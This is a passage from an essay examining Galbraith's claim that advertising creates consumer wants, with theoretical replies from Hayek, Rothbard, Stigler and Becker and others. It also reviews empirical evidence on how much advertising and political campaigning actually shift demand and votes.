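Hayek then accuses Galbraith of exploiting an ambiguity. Galbraith writes that wants are "dependent on" production or are its "fruits", which suggests, without quite asserting, that producers determine what people want. Hayek accepts that people discover what they want by looking at their neighbors and at what the shops display, and then choose what they like best. But he denies that a particular producer can decide what a particular consumer will want. Every producer tries to, but so do its rivals, and many other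 things also influence the customer. Together the producers shape only one part of the surroundings in which people form their tastes. Hayek concedes that if a producer really could determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

Hayek adds that some people in Europe used to go short of food to keep up a respectable appearance, and nobody would infer that they had more income than they could use. Likewise, people who are persuaded to spend unwisely may still have important unmet needs.

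### Does the reply reach the supplier?

I think Hayek's reply succeeds against the urgency premise as Galbraith wrote it. The premise covers any want created by the process that satisfies it, and the want for novels is one of these. Galbraith could not save the premise by calling the taste for Austen spontaneous, since that taste plainly isn't.

Hayek's reply shows that a created want can be important, but a defender of more output has to show that satisfying the want is a gain. Teachers defend poetry lessons by saying that poetry enlarges people's lives, not merely that pupils will want poems afterwards. That reason is separate from the want, and teachers would give it even for pupils who never came to like poetry. Galbraith's careful conclusion, that satisfying wants cannot by itself prove that more output raises welfare, leaves room for such reasons. Hayek's reply therefore refutes the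 claim that goods satisfying created wants have zero value, but it does not refute this conclusion.

A defender of Galbraith might narrow the premise so that a want fails to count only when the supplier created it for profit. This would exempt wants created by schools, but it would still exclude a taste for Trollope that began with a publisher's advertisement, and a reader who discovered him that way enjoys him no less. The supplier's profit does make the purchase weaker evidence that the buyer benefits. Similarly, an employer learns less from a glowing reference by the applicant's brother than from the same words by a stranger, though the brother's reference may be true.

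Hayek's point about rivals addresses the individual supplier, and it is a good answer to the revised sequence, as the later history of General Motors suggests. It is a weaker objection to the dependence effect, which concerns producers as a group. Rival soft-drink companies may cancel out each other's efforts to influence which cola people drink, but all of them want people to drink more cola. Few advertisers urge people to buy less and take longer holidays.

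Hayek also relies on the example of friends and neighbors to offset a producer's pressure. Yet he notes that consumers swayed by advertising influence others, so neighbors can spread an advertiser's influence as well as resist it. The word "determine" also sets a very high standard. If all soft-drink advertising together raised consumption by 5%, producers would not have determined demand, but they would still have created some of the demand they cite in their own defense.

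Galbraith anticipated the rivalry objection. In a note, he grants that firms often advertise to take customers from each other, and says that this competition ordinarily creates wants as a by-product. His disagreement with Hayek about suppliers comes down to how large this effect is, which neither of them estimated.

### Rothbard's question about market research

Murray Rothbard, an American economist of the same Austrian school, raised a more practical objection in *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*, a section of his treatise *Man, Economy, and State* (1962). Firms spend large sums to find out what consumers want, which they would have no reason to do if they could create those wants by advertising. They would also have no need to fear losses, since they could sell whatever they made.

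Rothbard thinks serving an existing want is also cheaper. If people already want a cleanser that works without rubbing, a firm can develop one and tell them about it. Persuading them that they need a blue cleanser because blue is the color of the sky would cost more and might fail. Customers can also test whether a cleanser works without rubbing, and if it doesn't, it will soon disappear from the market. Rothbard adds that voters have no such test of politicians' claims, and that Galbraith ignored tax-funded government propaganda.

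The objection refutes the idea that firms can sell anything. It doesn't show that they create no wants, because a firm that hopes to influence people has reason to study them. Market research also has a place within the revised sequence, where it helps the firm choose among the things it could make. Surveys may pick up wants that the firm's earlier advertising created, so a firm that follows them faithfully may still be responding partly to its own influence.

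Trying a product protects customers better with some products than with others. Anyone can tell whether a cleanser works without rubbing, but it is much harder to check whether a perfume makes its wearer more attractive or a vitamin pill has prevented a cold. And if a firm has persuaded customers that blue cleansers are better, its blue cleanser will pass their test.

Rothbard also argued that even if extra goods matter less to people as they get richer, it doesn't follow that they don't matter at all. People go on working for their last thousand dollars of income, so the goods it buys must be worth more to them than the leisure they give up. That is a fair reply to anyone who believes affluent people are sated, but Galbraith can answer that advertising produces the willingness to work for those goods. The argument then becomes circular, and observing that people buy things cannot settle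 it.

### Three views of advertising

Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, sorts economists' explanations of why people respond to advertisements into three views. On the persuasive view, advertising changes people's tastes and creates brand loyalty, which lets firms charge more and keeps out new competitors. On the informative view, it tells people what is for sale, where and at what price, which makes markets more competitive. On the complementary view, people consume the advertising along with the product, and their tastes stay the same. For example, a watch might bring its owner more prestige because a campaign has made the brand famous.

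Galbraith takes the persuasive view of advertising. The informative view denies the dependence effect, at least for advertising, because telling someone that a shop exists does not create the want that takes them there. This is easier to believe of a supermarket's price list than of a poster that shows only a bottle and a sunset. In the 1970s the economist Phillip Nelson argued that even the poster carries information. Reminding people of a brand is most profitable when those who have tried it want it again, so heavy advertising suggests that the product is good. Bagwell notes that this signal is unreliable, because a shoddy product may cost so little to make that its seller gains even more from each extra sale.

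Bagwell reviews several decades of evidence and concludes that no single view of advertising holds in all settings. Galbraith's view therefore holds in some settings but not others, and we can learn little about how much demand advertisers create from how much they spend.

### Judging advertising by tastes before or after it

If advertising has changed what someone wants, an economist judging whether it did any good has to choose between the old wants and the new ones as the standard. Galbraith's phrase "ex advertising" implies the old ones. The British economist Dorothea Braithwaite had made the same choice in 1928, treating demand before the advertising as the consumer's true preference. She showed that, by this standard, a monopolist's advertising can benefit consumers only if the price falls. But it isn't obvious that the old tastes should be the standard, since they would imply that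 someone who has learned to like olives makes a mistake every time they eat one.

In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) make a case against advertising without settling the dispute between Galbraith and Hayek. They accept that advertising changes tastes and argue that markets supply too much of it even when welfare is judged by the new tastes.

An invented example shows why. A company is the only maker of a fancy soap that costs it $1 a bar. A typical customer values the first bar each month at $5, the second at $4 and the third at $2, and buys any bar worth at least its price. The company earns the most by charging $4, which sells two bars for a monthly profit of $6 per customer. It then runs an advertising campaign that raises the values to $6, $5 and $4.50. Its best price is now $4.50, which sells three bars for a profit of $10.50, a gain of $4.50 before counting the cost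 of the campaign.

By the new tastes, the campaign's only real benefit is a third bar that is worth $4.50 to the customer and costs $1 to make, a gain of $3.50. The company's profit rises by $4.50, but the other dollar is a transfer from the customer, who now pays 50 cents more for each of the two bars they were already buying. The company will therefore pay up to $4.50 per customer for a campaign worth no more than $3.50. By the old tastes, the third bar is worth only $2, so the campaign is worth $1. A campaign that costs $4 per customer is profitable for the company but wasteful by either standard.

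Dixit and Norman assume, as Galbraith does, that advertising creates wants, but they do not assume that created wants lack urgency. Their result is also narrower than his. In the example, judged by the new tastes, there is too much advertising but not too much soap, because the third bar is worth far more than it costs to make. Galbraith's doubt about output itself requires judging by the old tastes or some other standard.

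The result depends on a simplification too. Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that it can fail when there is more than one consumer. Suppose Ann buys a bar and Ben does not, and then a campaign makes Ben value it much more than Ann does. At the higher price, Ben buys the bar and Ann stops. Judged by the new tastes, the bar has gone to the person who values it more, a gain that Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves out. So advertising that raises prices is not necessarily excessive.

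### Stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker quote Galbraith and say they directly oppose him. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people, and use prices and incomes to explain every change in what people buy.

For this to work, they have to change what a taste is for. People do not want shoes or soap as such, on their account, but more basic things such as prestige or cleanliness, which they produce at home out of purchases, time and skill. In the simplest version

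Z = g(A) · x

where x is the number of shoes, A the advertising behind them, g(A) the prestige per pair, and Z the total prestige. The price of a unit of prestige is then the price of a pair of shoes divided by g. If a $60 pair yields one unit, prestige costs $60. If a campaign raises the yield to one and a half units, prestige costs $40, and the customer may buy more of it. On this account the customer wants prestige exactly as much as before, and the campaign has only made it cheaper to get.

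Stigler and Becker also have an answer for literature, though their example is music. The more good music people hear, the more they tend to want, and the usual explanation is that their taste has grown. Stigler and Becker argue instead that listening builds skill, so each later hour yields more enjoyment. A habit like heroin use works in reverse. Past use makes each later dose yield less, so a user may take more while enjoying it less.

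If this is right, there are no created wants, and Galbraith's argument has nothing to apply to. But they say the proposal cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. So it gives economists another way to describe the cases Galbraith worried about, but no evidence that he misread them.

Its defense of the market is also weaker than it first appears. Advertising raises g, they write, because it makes the household believe "correctly or incorrectly" that it gets more from the product. If the belief is false, the customer has paid for prestige or cleanliness that the product doesn't provide. Advertising has then changed the customer's beliefs rather than tastes, but the purchase is no better as evidence of welfare.

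They also assume, for simplicity, that one firm's advertising doesn't change the value of its competitors' products. For goods bought for prestige, this leaves out the effect Keynes and Galbraith had in mind, since one family's grander car makes the neighbors' cars look shabbier.

### Advertising as part of the product

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, keep tastes stable but treat advertisements as things people consume. A person's satisfaction depends on both the product and its advertising, and more advertising makes an extra unit of the product worth more. Marginal Revolution's *Did Gary Becker prove that advertising is informative?* (2006) gives the example of Nike shoes, which make their owner cool only if he has the shoes and the advertisements have given them a cool image among his friends. The shoes would be less useful to him without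 the campaign, but that doesn't count against them, just as needing butter doesn't count against bread.

This challenges Galbraith's subtraction. He asks what the goods would be worth without the advertising, finds zero, and treats that as their real value. If advertising is part of what the buyer enjoys, he should count the value of the goods and the advertising together. Sales that depend on the campaign still belong in the self-produced share, but the customer has got something for the money.

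Under the theory, an advertisement can lower a person's satisfaction and still raise demand for the product, and Becker and Murphy find that there can be too much advertising or too little. People will pay for an advertisement they enjoy, but they must be compensated for watching one they dislike, perhaps with a free television program. Quiggin (2006), in *becker and murphy on advertising*, infers that most of what people think of as advertising must be an economic bad, since few would sit through it without the program.

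He also notes that an advertisement can work by making people discontented with what they already own. Suppose a man gets 10 points of satisfaction from his old car and would get 12 from a new one, so he would give up at most 2 points' worth of other things to switch. A campaign then makes his old car feel shabby, so that it gives him only 6 points, while the new one would give him 11. He will now give up as much as 5 points' worth to switch, though he is worse off than before whether he buys or not. His underlying tastes have not changed, yet his situation is very close to that of Galbraith's man with the demons.

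Becker and Murphy would reply that television viewers have accepted the program as compensation for the advertisements. That holds when people choose to watch, but Bagwell gives the counterexample of an advertisement on a passing bus, which people see without agreeing to and without getting anything in return.

### Later defenses of Galbraith

Some of Galbraith's later defenders say that critics answered the wrong argument. Chirat (2020), in *A reappraisal of Galbraith’s challenge to Consumer Sovereignty*, argues that readers have often misunderstood the conception of preferences behind his theory of consumption. On this reading, Galbraith was challenging consumer sovereignty itself, and so the logic by which welfare economists move from preferences to welfare. This fits the cautious form of his conclusion better than the claim of zero marginal utility does. It also makes the models with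 stable tastes look less like refutations, because they assume the step he was questioning.

In a 2008 article, the economist Amitava Dutt connected the dependence effect with research on happiness. A measure of well-being that does not rely on purchases could break the circularity in Rothbard's and Galbraith's arguments. If people in rich countries grew no happier as their consumption rose, that would support the careful conclusion. It would support the passive branch of the argument more than the active one, though, since people who compare themselves with their neighbors would produce the same pattern without any advertising. Economists still dispute whether the pattern exists.

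Chirat (2024), in *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society*, argues that online advertising, which platforms target at individuals based on their behavior, strengthens both the dependence effect and the revised sequence. It may well do so, since a seller who knows a person's habits can choose when and how to appeal to them. But targeting also helps sellers find people who already want their products, which is one way Nelson thought advertising served consumers. Good targeting therefore does not show whether an advertiser created its audience's wants or only found people who already had them.

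## How much consumer demand advertising produces

Economists have since tried many times to measure the effect that Galbraith and Hayek argued about. They have mostly studied groceries, because shops record every sale and monitoring companies log every television commercial. Most of these studies estimate how much more one brand sells when it advertises a little more, but Galbraith's claim was about the advertising of all sellers together.

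### What a little more television advertising sells

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated how television advertising affects sales of 288 established American brands of packaged goods, including Gatorade and Chobani yogurt. They combined weekly sales from about 12,700 shops between 2010 and 2014 with estimates of how many households in each local television market saw each brand's commercials. For each brand, they calculated an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%.

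Comparing advertising with sales overstates the effect of advertising, because firms advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy. A maker of sports drinks, for example, advertises in summer, when people are thirsty anyway. Across the 288 brands, this simple comparison gives a median elasticity of 0.030. When Shapiro and colleagues compared each shop only with itself and allowed for the time of year and national trends, the median fell to 0.014. About half of the apparent effect had come from firms' choices about where and when to advertise.

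The remaining differences in advertising come largely from accidents in how airtime is sold. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, and agencies buy in bulk and divide the slots among their clients. Middlemen sell the leftovers cheaply, in bundles that can include slots the buyer didn't particularly want. A brand may therefore run more commercials in Denver than in Phoenix one week for reasons unrelated to demand in either city. As a check, Shapiro and colleagues compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where people see different amounts of advertising, and got almost the same median.

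The median elasticity was 0.014, so a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more (2^0.014 ≈ 1.0098). The mean was higher, at 0.023, because a few brands had large estimates. These long-run figures include the sales that a commercial brings in over the following year, assuming that 90% of its effect survives from each week to the next. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 26% were clearly positive and 7% were clearly negative. Small samples don't explain the weak results, since the median was even lower, at 0.0085, among the 157 brands that Shapiro and colleagues could measure most precisely.

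At these elasticities, most brands lose money on the last advertisements they buy. A brand with the median sales in the sample, $341 million a year, and the median television budget, $10.5 million, would spend $105,000 to advertise 1% more and gain about $48,000 in sales. If the manufacturer's margin is 30%, those sales earn it about $14,000, so it loses 86% of what it spent. Shapiro and colleagues calculated the return on each week's advertising for each brand. At the same margin, the median return was a loss of 88%, and more than 80% of brands lost money.

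They suggest that managers may fear for their jobs if their campaigns prove unprofitable, or may start with an inflated idea of what advertising does. Returns are also so noisy, as Randall Lewis and Justin Rao found with online campaigns, that a firm may never notice it is losing money on advertising.

These results are hard to reconcile with the revised sequence, in which a large firm can persuade the public to buy whatever it decides to make. But they come from brands that most shoppers already knew, so they may not apply to new products, which people can learn more about from advertising.

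### Older and larger estimates

Earlier reviews that averaged the published studies found long-run elasticities above 0.15, which would mean that doubling a brand's advertising raises its sales by 11% or more. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that publication bias inflated those averages, because studies that find a clear effect are easier to publish than studies that find none. They avoided this problem by using a fixed rule to choose brands and reporting every result.

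Experiments from the 1980s give a figure in between. In a split-cable test, a cable company sends different advertising to matched groups of households in the same town, and researchers track what each group buys. *How TV-Advertising Works* (Lodish 1995) analyzed 389 of these tests and found that raising a brand's advertising budget relative to its competitors' generally did not increase sales. According to Shapiro and colleagues, the average elasticity for established products was 0.05, so doubling the advertising would raise sales by about 3.5%. Because households were assigned at random, these tests are better evidence than the published averages, but each had at most about 3,000 households and could easily miss a small effect.

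Some campaigns did much better than the average. In the snack maker Frito-Lay's own tests, the advertisements that worked raised sales volume by 15% on average, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How and When Advertising Works*. It also reports Lodish's conclusion that when an advertisement works in the short term, its long-term effect is about twice as large.

Shapiro and colleagues think television advertising may have become less effective since the 1980s, which would explain why their mean of 0.023 is about half of Lodish's 0.05. But Hu, Hayati and colleagues, in *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests*, describe tests completed up to 2003 suggesting that advertising for established products had been working better since the mid-1990s. Both could be right if the decline came later, but the two groups also used different methods, which alone could account for the difference between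 the means.

### From the last advertisement to all of them

An elasticity describes the marginal effect, but the self-produced share of a brand's sales depends on the total effect. The formula that Shapiro and colleagues fitted gives a value for the total too:

log Q = β · log(1 + A) + the effects of price, season, shop and so on

Here Q is the quantity sold, β is the elasticity, and A is the brand's advertising stock: this week's advertising, plus 90% of last week's, plus 81% of the week before's, and so on back for a year. If A fell to zero and nothing else changed, sales would shrink by a factor of (1 + A)^β. The self-produced share would then be

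1 − (1 + A)^(−β)

This formula measures advertising in gross rating points, where one point means that 1% of a market's television households saw a commercial once. The median brand ran 35.5 points a week, so an average household saw one of its commercials about every three weeks. At that rate the stock builds up to about 354. With an elasticity of 0.014, the self-produced share is 1 − 355^(−0.014), or about 8%. With the mean elasticity of 0.023, it is about 13%.

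So the same brand might gain 1% in sales from doubling its advertising and lose 8% from stopping it. This is plausible, because the first commercials remind people that the brand exists and later ones mostly repeat the reminder. But the 8% is an extrapolation. After Shapiro and colleagues allowed for shops, seasons and trends, the median brand's advertising stock typically varied by only 3%, or about 11 points, around its average of 354. The data therefore show how sales respond near 354, and the estimates between there and zero come from the formula.

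The formula also attributes much of the effect to low levels of advertising, where there are hardly any data. Half of the 8% would come from the first 18 points of stock, but fewer than one brand in a hundred advertised so little on average. Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's steep slope at low levels drives their estimates of returns there. They also fitted a more flexible curve and got similar elasticities, but they calculated those from the middle half of each brand's observed stock.

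The 8% depends heavily on the unit used to count commercials. If they had counted commercials seen per household, making the stock 3.54 instead of 354, and had found the same response of sales at that level, the share would be less than 3%, even with the same viewers and purchases. The share would fall because the "1" in the formula would stand for one commercial per household instead of a hundredth of one, which makes the curve much less steep near zero.

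Both numbers also leave out every advertisement more than a year old, and all advertising outside television.

### Switching brands and wanting more

An advertising elasticity includes all the extra sales that ads bring Gatorade, whether the buyers would otherwise have drunk another sports drink or tap water. Only the sales to people who would otherwise have drunk tap water bear on Galbraith's argument.

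Advertising can create new demand or take customers from rivals, and one way to separate the two is to look at what a brand's advertising does to its rivals. Shapiro and colleagues estimated the effect of the leading competitor's advertising on each brand and found a median of 0.003 and a mean of −0.003. These near-zero averages don't rule out brands taking customers from each other. If a brand with an elasticity of 0.014 took all its extra customers from a single rival of the same size, the effect on the rival would be only −0.014. That would be very hard to detect because the estimates varied widely, with a tenth below −0.125 and a tenth above 0.109.

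A better test is to stop the advertising of a whole group of competitors and see whether people spend less in total. Something close to this happened in the German state of Saarland in 2021, when shops selling clothes, furniture and electronics had to stay closed because of COVID-19. Their owners complained that supermarkets could still sell and advertise similar goods, so the state banned grocers from advertising anything but food. *The Effect of an Ad Ban on Retailer Sales* (Gabel, Molitor and Spann, 2024) reports that grocers decided it was cheaper to stop delivering their weekly leaflets in Saarland than to print a special version, because the state has only about 1.2% of Germany's population. For three weeks in March, they sent out no printed advertising there.

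Gabel and colleagues compared 56 stores of one national grocery chain on both sides of the border between Saarland and neighboring Rhineland-Palatinate. The chain's sales in Saarland fell by 6% relative to its sales in Rhineland-Palatinate. Customers spent as much per trip as before but made about 5% fewer trips, and the losses were larger on days when new special offers began.

Total grocery spending hardly changed. In a panel of about 1,800 households that recorded their shopping, it fell by an estimated 0.8% in Saarland, which was not statistically significant. Shoppers seem to have moved from chains that attract customers with weekly special offers to chains that rely on them less. The leaflets' self-produced share was about 6% of one chain's sales but perhaps 1% of all grocery sales, or none. The example of the two soft-drink companies has the same gap between gross and net effects.

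Only about 400 of the households lived in Saarland, so the estimate for the whole market is rough, compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 6% to a rise of 4%. Groceries are also a poor test of contrived wants, since Galbraith himself made an exception of hunger. A leaflet that lists prices is closer to information than to persuasion, and three weeks is too short for tastes to fade. The pandemic may have affected the result too, although Gabel and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with infection rates or with how much people moved around. Gabel also consults for a company linked to the chain that supplied the sales data.

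### Estimates for whole economies

Some economists compare a country's total advertising with its total consumption instead of studying individual markets. Marattin (2008) did this for Italy between 1980 and 2000 in *The Impact of Advertising on Aggregate Consumption* and estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.16. Taken literally, doubling all advertising would raise Italians' consumption by about 12%.

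This is hard to believe given the estimates for single brands. The national elasticity should usually be smaller than a single brand's, because customers won from rivals cancel out in the national total. A likelier explanation is that firms spend more on advertising when business is good. In the United States, advertising rises and falls with national output, and its swings are more than twice as large.

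In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Molinari and Turino (2018) tried to get around this problem by fitting a model of the entire American economy to quarterly data from 1976 to 2006. In the model, a household gets satisfaction only from consumption above a certain level, and advertising raises that level. The more advertising people see, the less content they are with what they have, so they work longer to buy more. One parameter, from 0 to 1, sets how far firms' advertising cancels out. At 1, firms only take customers from one another, and at 0 every campaign adds to total demand. The estimate was 0.593, with a 90% interval from 0.354 to 0.822.

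In the model, advertising raises long-run consumption by 6.8% and hours worked by 11%, compared with an identical economy in which advertising is banned. Households are worse off because the extra goods don't make up for the extra work. Advertising would then produce about 6% of total consumption. The 90% interval for the rise in consumption is wide, from 0.4% to 17.3%. If the parameter is set to 1, advertising lowers consumption by 1.6%, because it uses up labor that could have produced goods.

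Molinari and Turino come closer than anyone else here to estimating what Galbraith claimed, but their model assumes much of it. In the model, advertising can only persuade people, by making them dissatisfied, and can't give them useful information such as where to find a cheaper boiler. The data help determine the size of the effect on consumption, but the finding that advertising leaves households worse off follows largely from how the model describes them.

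Molinari and Turino don't estimate the strength of advertising from people's responses to it either. They set it at the level that would lead profit-maximizing firms to spend about 2.9% of national output on advertising, as American firms do. This assumes that firms spend the most profitable amount. If they spend too much, as Shapiro and colleagues found for most packaged-goods brands, this method overstates how well advertising works, and the 6.8% is probably too high.

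### Facebook users who see no advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned about 0.5% of its users to a group that sees no ads in the newsfeed. Users are assigned when they join and never change groups. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) uses this group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users.

In 2022, researchers surveyed 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries, some from a group that saw no advertisements and some from the rest. They offered each person a random amount between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. People knew that some of those who accepted would really be paid, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The median user without advertisements wanted $31.95, and the median user with them wanted $31.04. The difference was not statistically significant, and the survey was large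 enough that it would probably have detected a difference of more than $3.18, or about 10%.

Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that advertisements send people to other sites or take the place of more absorbing posts.

The experiment measures what Facebook is worth to its users, not whether its advertisements create wants. Suppose an advertisement persuades a woman that she needs a garden sofa. She spends $600 on it and is pleased, or she can't afford it and feels worse about her old chairs. Either way, she may value Facebook as much as before, because the advertisement affected her finances or how she feels about her garden. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that even a rise in purchases could come from either information or persuasion. Still, comparing the two groups' total spending would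 show whether advertising on Facebook makes people buy more or only buy different things.

The result also applies only to individuals who stop seeing advertisements while everyone else continues to see them. If Facebook stopped showing advertisements to everyone, the products on sale, their prices and the posts on the site might all change. Four of the seven authors work for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth worked there during the research. The other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. The study required Meta's cooperation, and the authors report its limits openly, but Meta depends on advertising revenue and so has an interest in the finding that advertising does its users no harm.

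### People who grew up with advertising

None of these experiments included anyone who grew up without advertising. Saarland's shoppers, for example, had been getting leaflets for years before the ban, so comparing them with their neighbors doesn't measure how earlier advertising had affected both groups. The bicycle company's holdout has the same limitation.

People who move offer some evidence of how large that lasting effect could be. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied Americans' purchases of packaged goods and where the buyers had lived before. A family that moves to another state finds the same shops, prices and commercials as its new neighbors, so if it buys different brands, its past is a likely reason. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that past experiences shape brand preferences, and that these preferences are highly persistent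 and explain 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

The estimates by Shapiro and colleagues largely leave out lasting preferences of this kind, because they compare each shop only with itself. If advertising built up a fondness for a brand in one region over 30 years, that fondness counts as a permanent feature of the region's shops. The total effect of advertising on a brand's sales could therefore be larger than the 8% from the formula.

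Past experience explains about 40% of the difference in a brand's market share between states, which helps to limit how much demand old advertising could have produced. If a coffee brand has 50% of the market in one state and 30% in another, past experience would account for about 8 of the 20 points between them. If old advertising had caused all 8, it would be responsible for 16% of the brand's sales in the stronger state, in addition to any effect it had in both states. That is surely too high, because past experience also includes what people's parents bought, which brand reached the local shops first and how cheap it was.

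This limit applies only to differences between places, and mostly to the choice of brand. Decades of coffee advertising could have strengthened the whole country's taste for coffee, which is the kind of effect Galbraith had in mind. If the advertising did so equally in both states, their market shares would be the same as if it had no effect.

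## How much parties and campaigns shape voters' opinions

Sixteen years before Galbraith published *The Affluent Society*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter made a similar argument about elections in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. He described the usual theory of democracy as holding that the people decide issues by electing representatives who carry out their will. For that will to deserve respect, he argued, citizens would need definite opinions formed independently of pressure groups and propaganda, because opinions "imposed upon the electorate" cannot be the starting point of the process. This is the independence assumption applied to votes, which Schumpeter stated openly in order to deny.

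Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, separates two complaints in Schumpeter's argument. The first is that the typical citizen has no definite opinion on most issues. Major political questions rarely touch his own life, so he puts less disciplined effort into them than into a game of bridge. The second is that politicians and interest groups can easily shape such indefinite opinions, much as advertisers shape demand. The popular will, which Schumpeter called a "manufactured will", is then "the product and not the motive power of the political process". His complaint covers honest persuasion as well as lies, because by propaganda he meant any presentation of facts and arguments intended to move opinion in a definite direction.

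If Schumpeter was right that parties shape what voters want, an election is much weaker evidence of voters' own wishes than it looks, and the winner could not claim that voters had independently asked for its programme. The election would still settle who governs. Schumpeter thought democracy amounted to no more than this, with rival leaders competing for votes and the people accepting or refusing them.

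Schumpeter thought that even if voters formed their opinions independently, elected politicians might not give them what they wanted. His example was the settlement with the Catholic Church that Napoleon imposed on France in 1801 and 1802, which was very popular. He thought elected politicians could never have agreed on it, because anticlerical and Catholic voters would each have held their own leaders to more extreme terms.

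Ingham accepts Schumpeter's unflattering picture of citizens but denies that it rules out popular control. He imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank but knows nothing about monetary policy and has no view on it. The banker will still avoid anything the autocrat might come to dislike, so the autocrat controls the bank without having an opinion. Voters might control a government in the same way. He also argues that voters keep this control despite some manipulation of their opinions, as long as no group dominates those opinions, and he sees no reason to expect domination where parties really compete.

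How far a party can influence voters is a factual question, and Schumpeter wrote that only "a laborious appraisal of a maze of conflicting evidence" could settle it. Researchers have since done much of that work, but some have measured votes and others have measured opinions on policy. Suppose a woman has voted for the same party for twenty years and opposes any cut in unemployment benefits. Her party announces a cut, and within a month she supports it. Her vote hasn't changed, so a study that records only votes would show no influence. But when the party next polls its supporters, the results will include approval that the party itself produced.

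### What one more campaign contact does to a vote

The best evidence on votes comes from campaigns that left some voters uncontacted for comparison. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier studies of American campaigns, most of them randomized, and added nine of their own. They examined how letters, phone calls, visits, leaflets and advertisements affected whom people supported.

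In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman describe this effect as zero. They estimate that a contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

Few of the earlier studies had measured the effects of conversations precisely. The interval for one canvassing estimate ran from −60 points to slightly above zero. For their nine new studies, Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door to talk about jobs and the economy. In the randomized studies of persuasion, the group first enrolled voters in an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that they would not connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then gave some voters a persuasive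 talk and others a talk on an unrelated subject, and the group surveyed everyone again. In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the talks had no detectable effect. When Kalla and Broockman pooled all the old and new studies of personal contact close to an election, the average effect was 0.58 points, and the interval still included zero.

The canvassers could persuade people. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, visits by the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. Kalla and Broockman think general elections differ because of the party label. In a primary all the candidates belong to one party, and in a referendum there is often no label at all, so voters have less to go on. In a general election most people learn what they want to know from the label, and by the last weeks they have already learned whatever else they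 care to remember from the news. Campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4, so the evidence there is weaker than Kalla and Broockman's summary suggests.

The timing of contact also matters. Three of the campaigns they examined contacted some voters months before a general election and others shortly before it. The table gives the change in support in percentage points, and only the effects in the first column are distinguishable from zero.

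| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in state legislative races | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television for Rick Perry, running for governor of Texas | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing in the 2016 Ohio Senate race | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Perry's advertisements lost their effect within a week. An experimenter who ran any of these campaigns in the spring and measured the effects only then would have concluded that campaigns persuade voters.

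Late persuasion appeared only where a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and a campaign had spent heavily to find the voters who minded. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who agreed with it, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The letters raised support for his opponent by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. They learned only by experimenting that the flyers seemed to win over black voters and put off white ones. Kalla and Broockman warn that such results could be flukes, since one or two of the 29 earlier estimates for the last two months would look significant by chance.

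Campaigns seem better at getting people to vote than at changing how they vote. One Working America experiment in North Carolina raised turnout by nearly two percentage points. That changes the vote totals without changing anyone's mind, because more of the party's existing supporters vote.

These studies avoid a problem with studies of whole campaigns, in which rivals' efforts can cancel out like those of the two soft-drink companies. A rival can't respond only to the households a canvasser visits unless it knows which ones the experimenter picked. The near-zero result therefore isn't just two strong campaigns offsetting each other.

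This is, however, the marginal effect of a single contact. If a campaign reached every voter ten times, each contact had the estimated effect of 0.13 points, and the effects added up, the total effect would be 1.3 points, enough to decide a close election. Experiments on single contacts cannot rule this out, but Kalla and Broockman suggest that a party committee could test it by randomizing its strategy across whole districts. The studies also do not show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning or a candidate took different positions.

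### Television in elections

Kalla and Broockman found only two usable trials of television advertising near a general election. The estimated effects were −0.4 and 1.2 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

For a 2020 article on the 2016 presidential race, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments testing 49 of the campaign's advertisements on about 34,000 people. The advertisements had small effects on how much people liked the candidates and how they meant to vote. The researchers looked for conditions in which the effects would be large, such as attack advertisements, battleground states or viewers from a particular party, but found similarly small effects everywhere. This makes it unlikely that the small average hides a few easily swayed groups. People answered soon after watching, so the experiments should have measured the effects before they faded.

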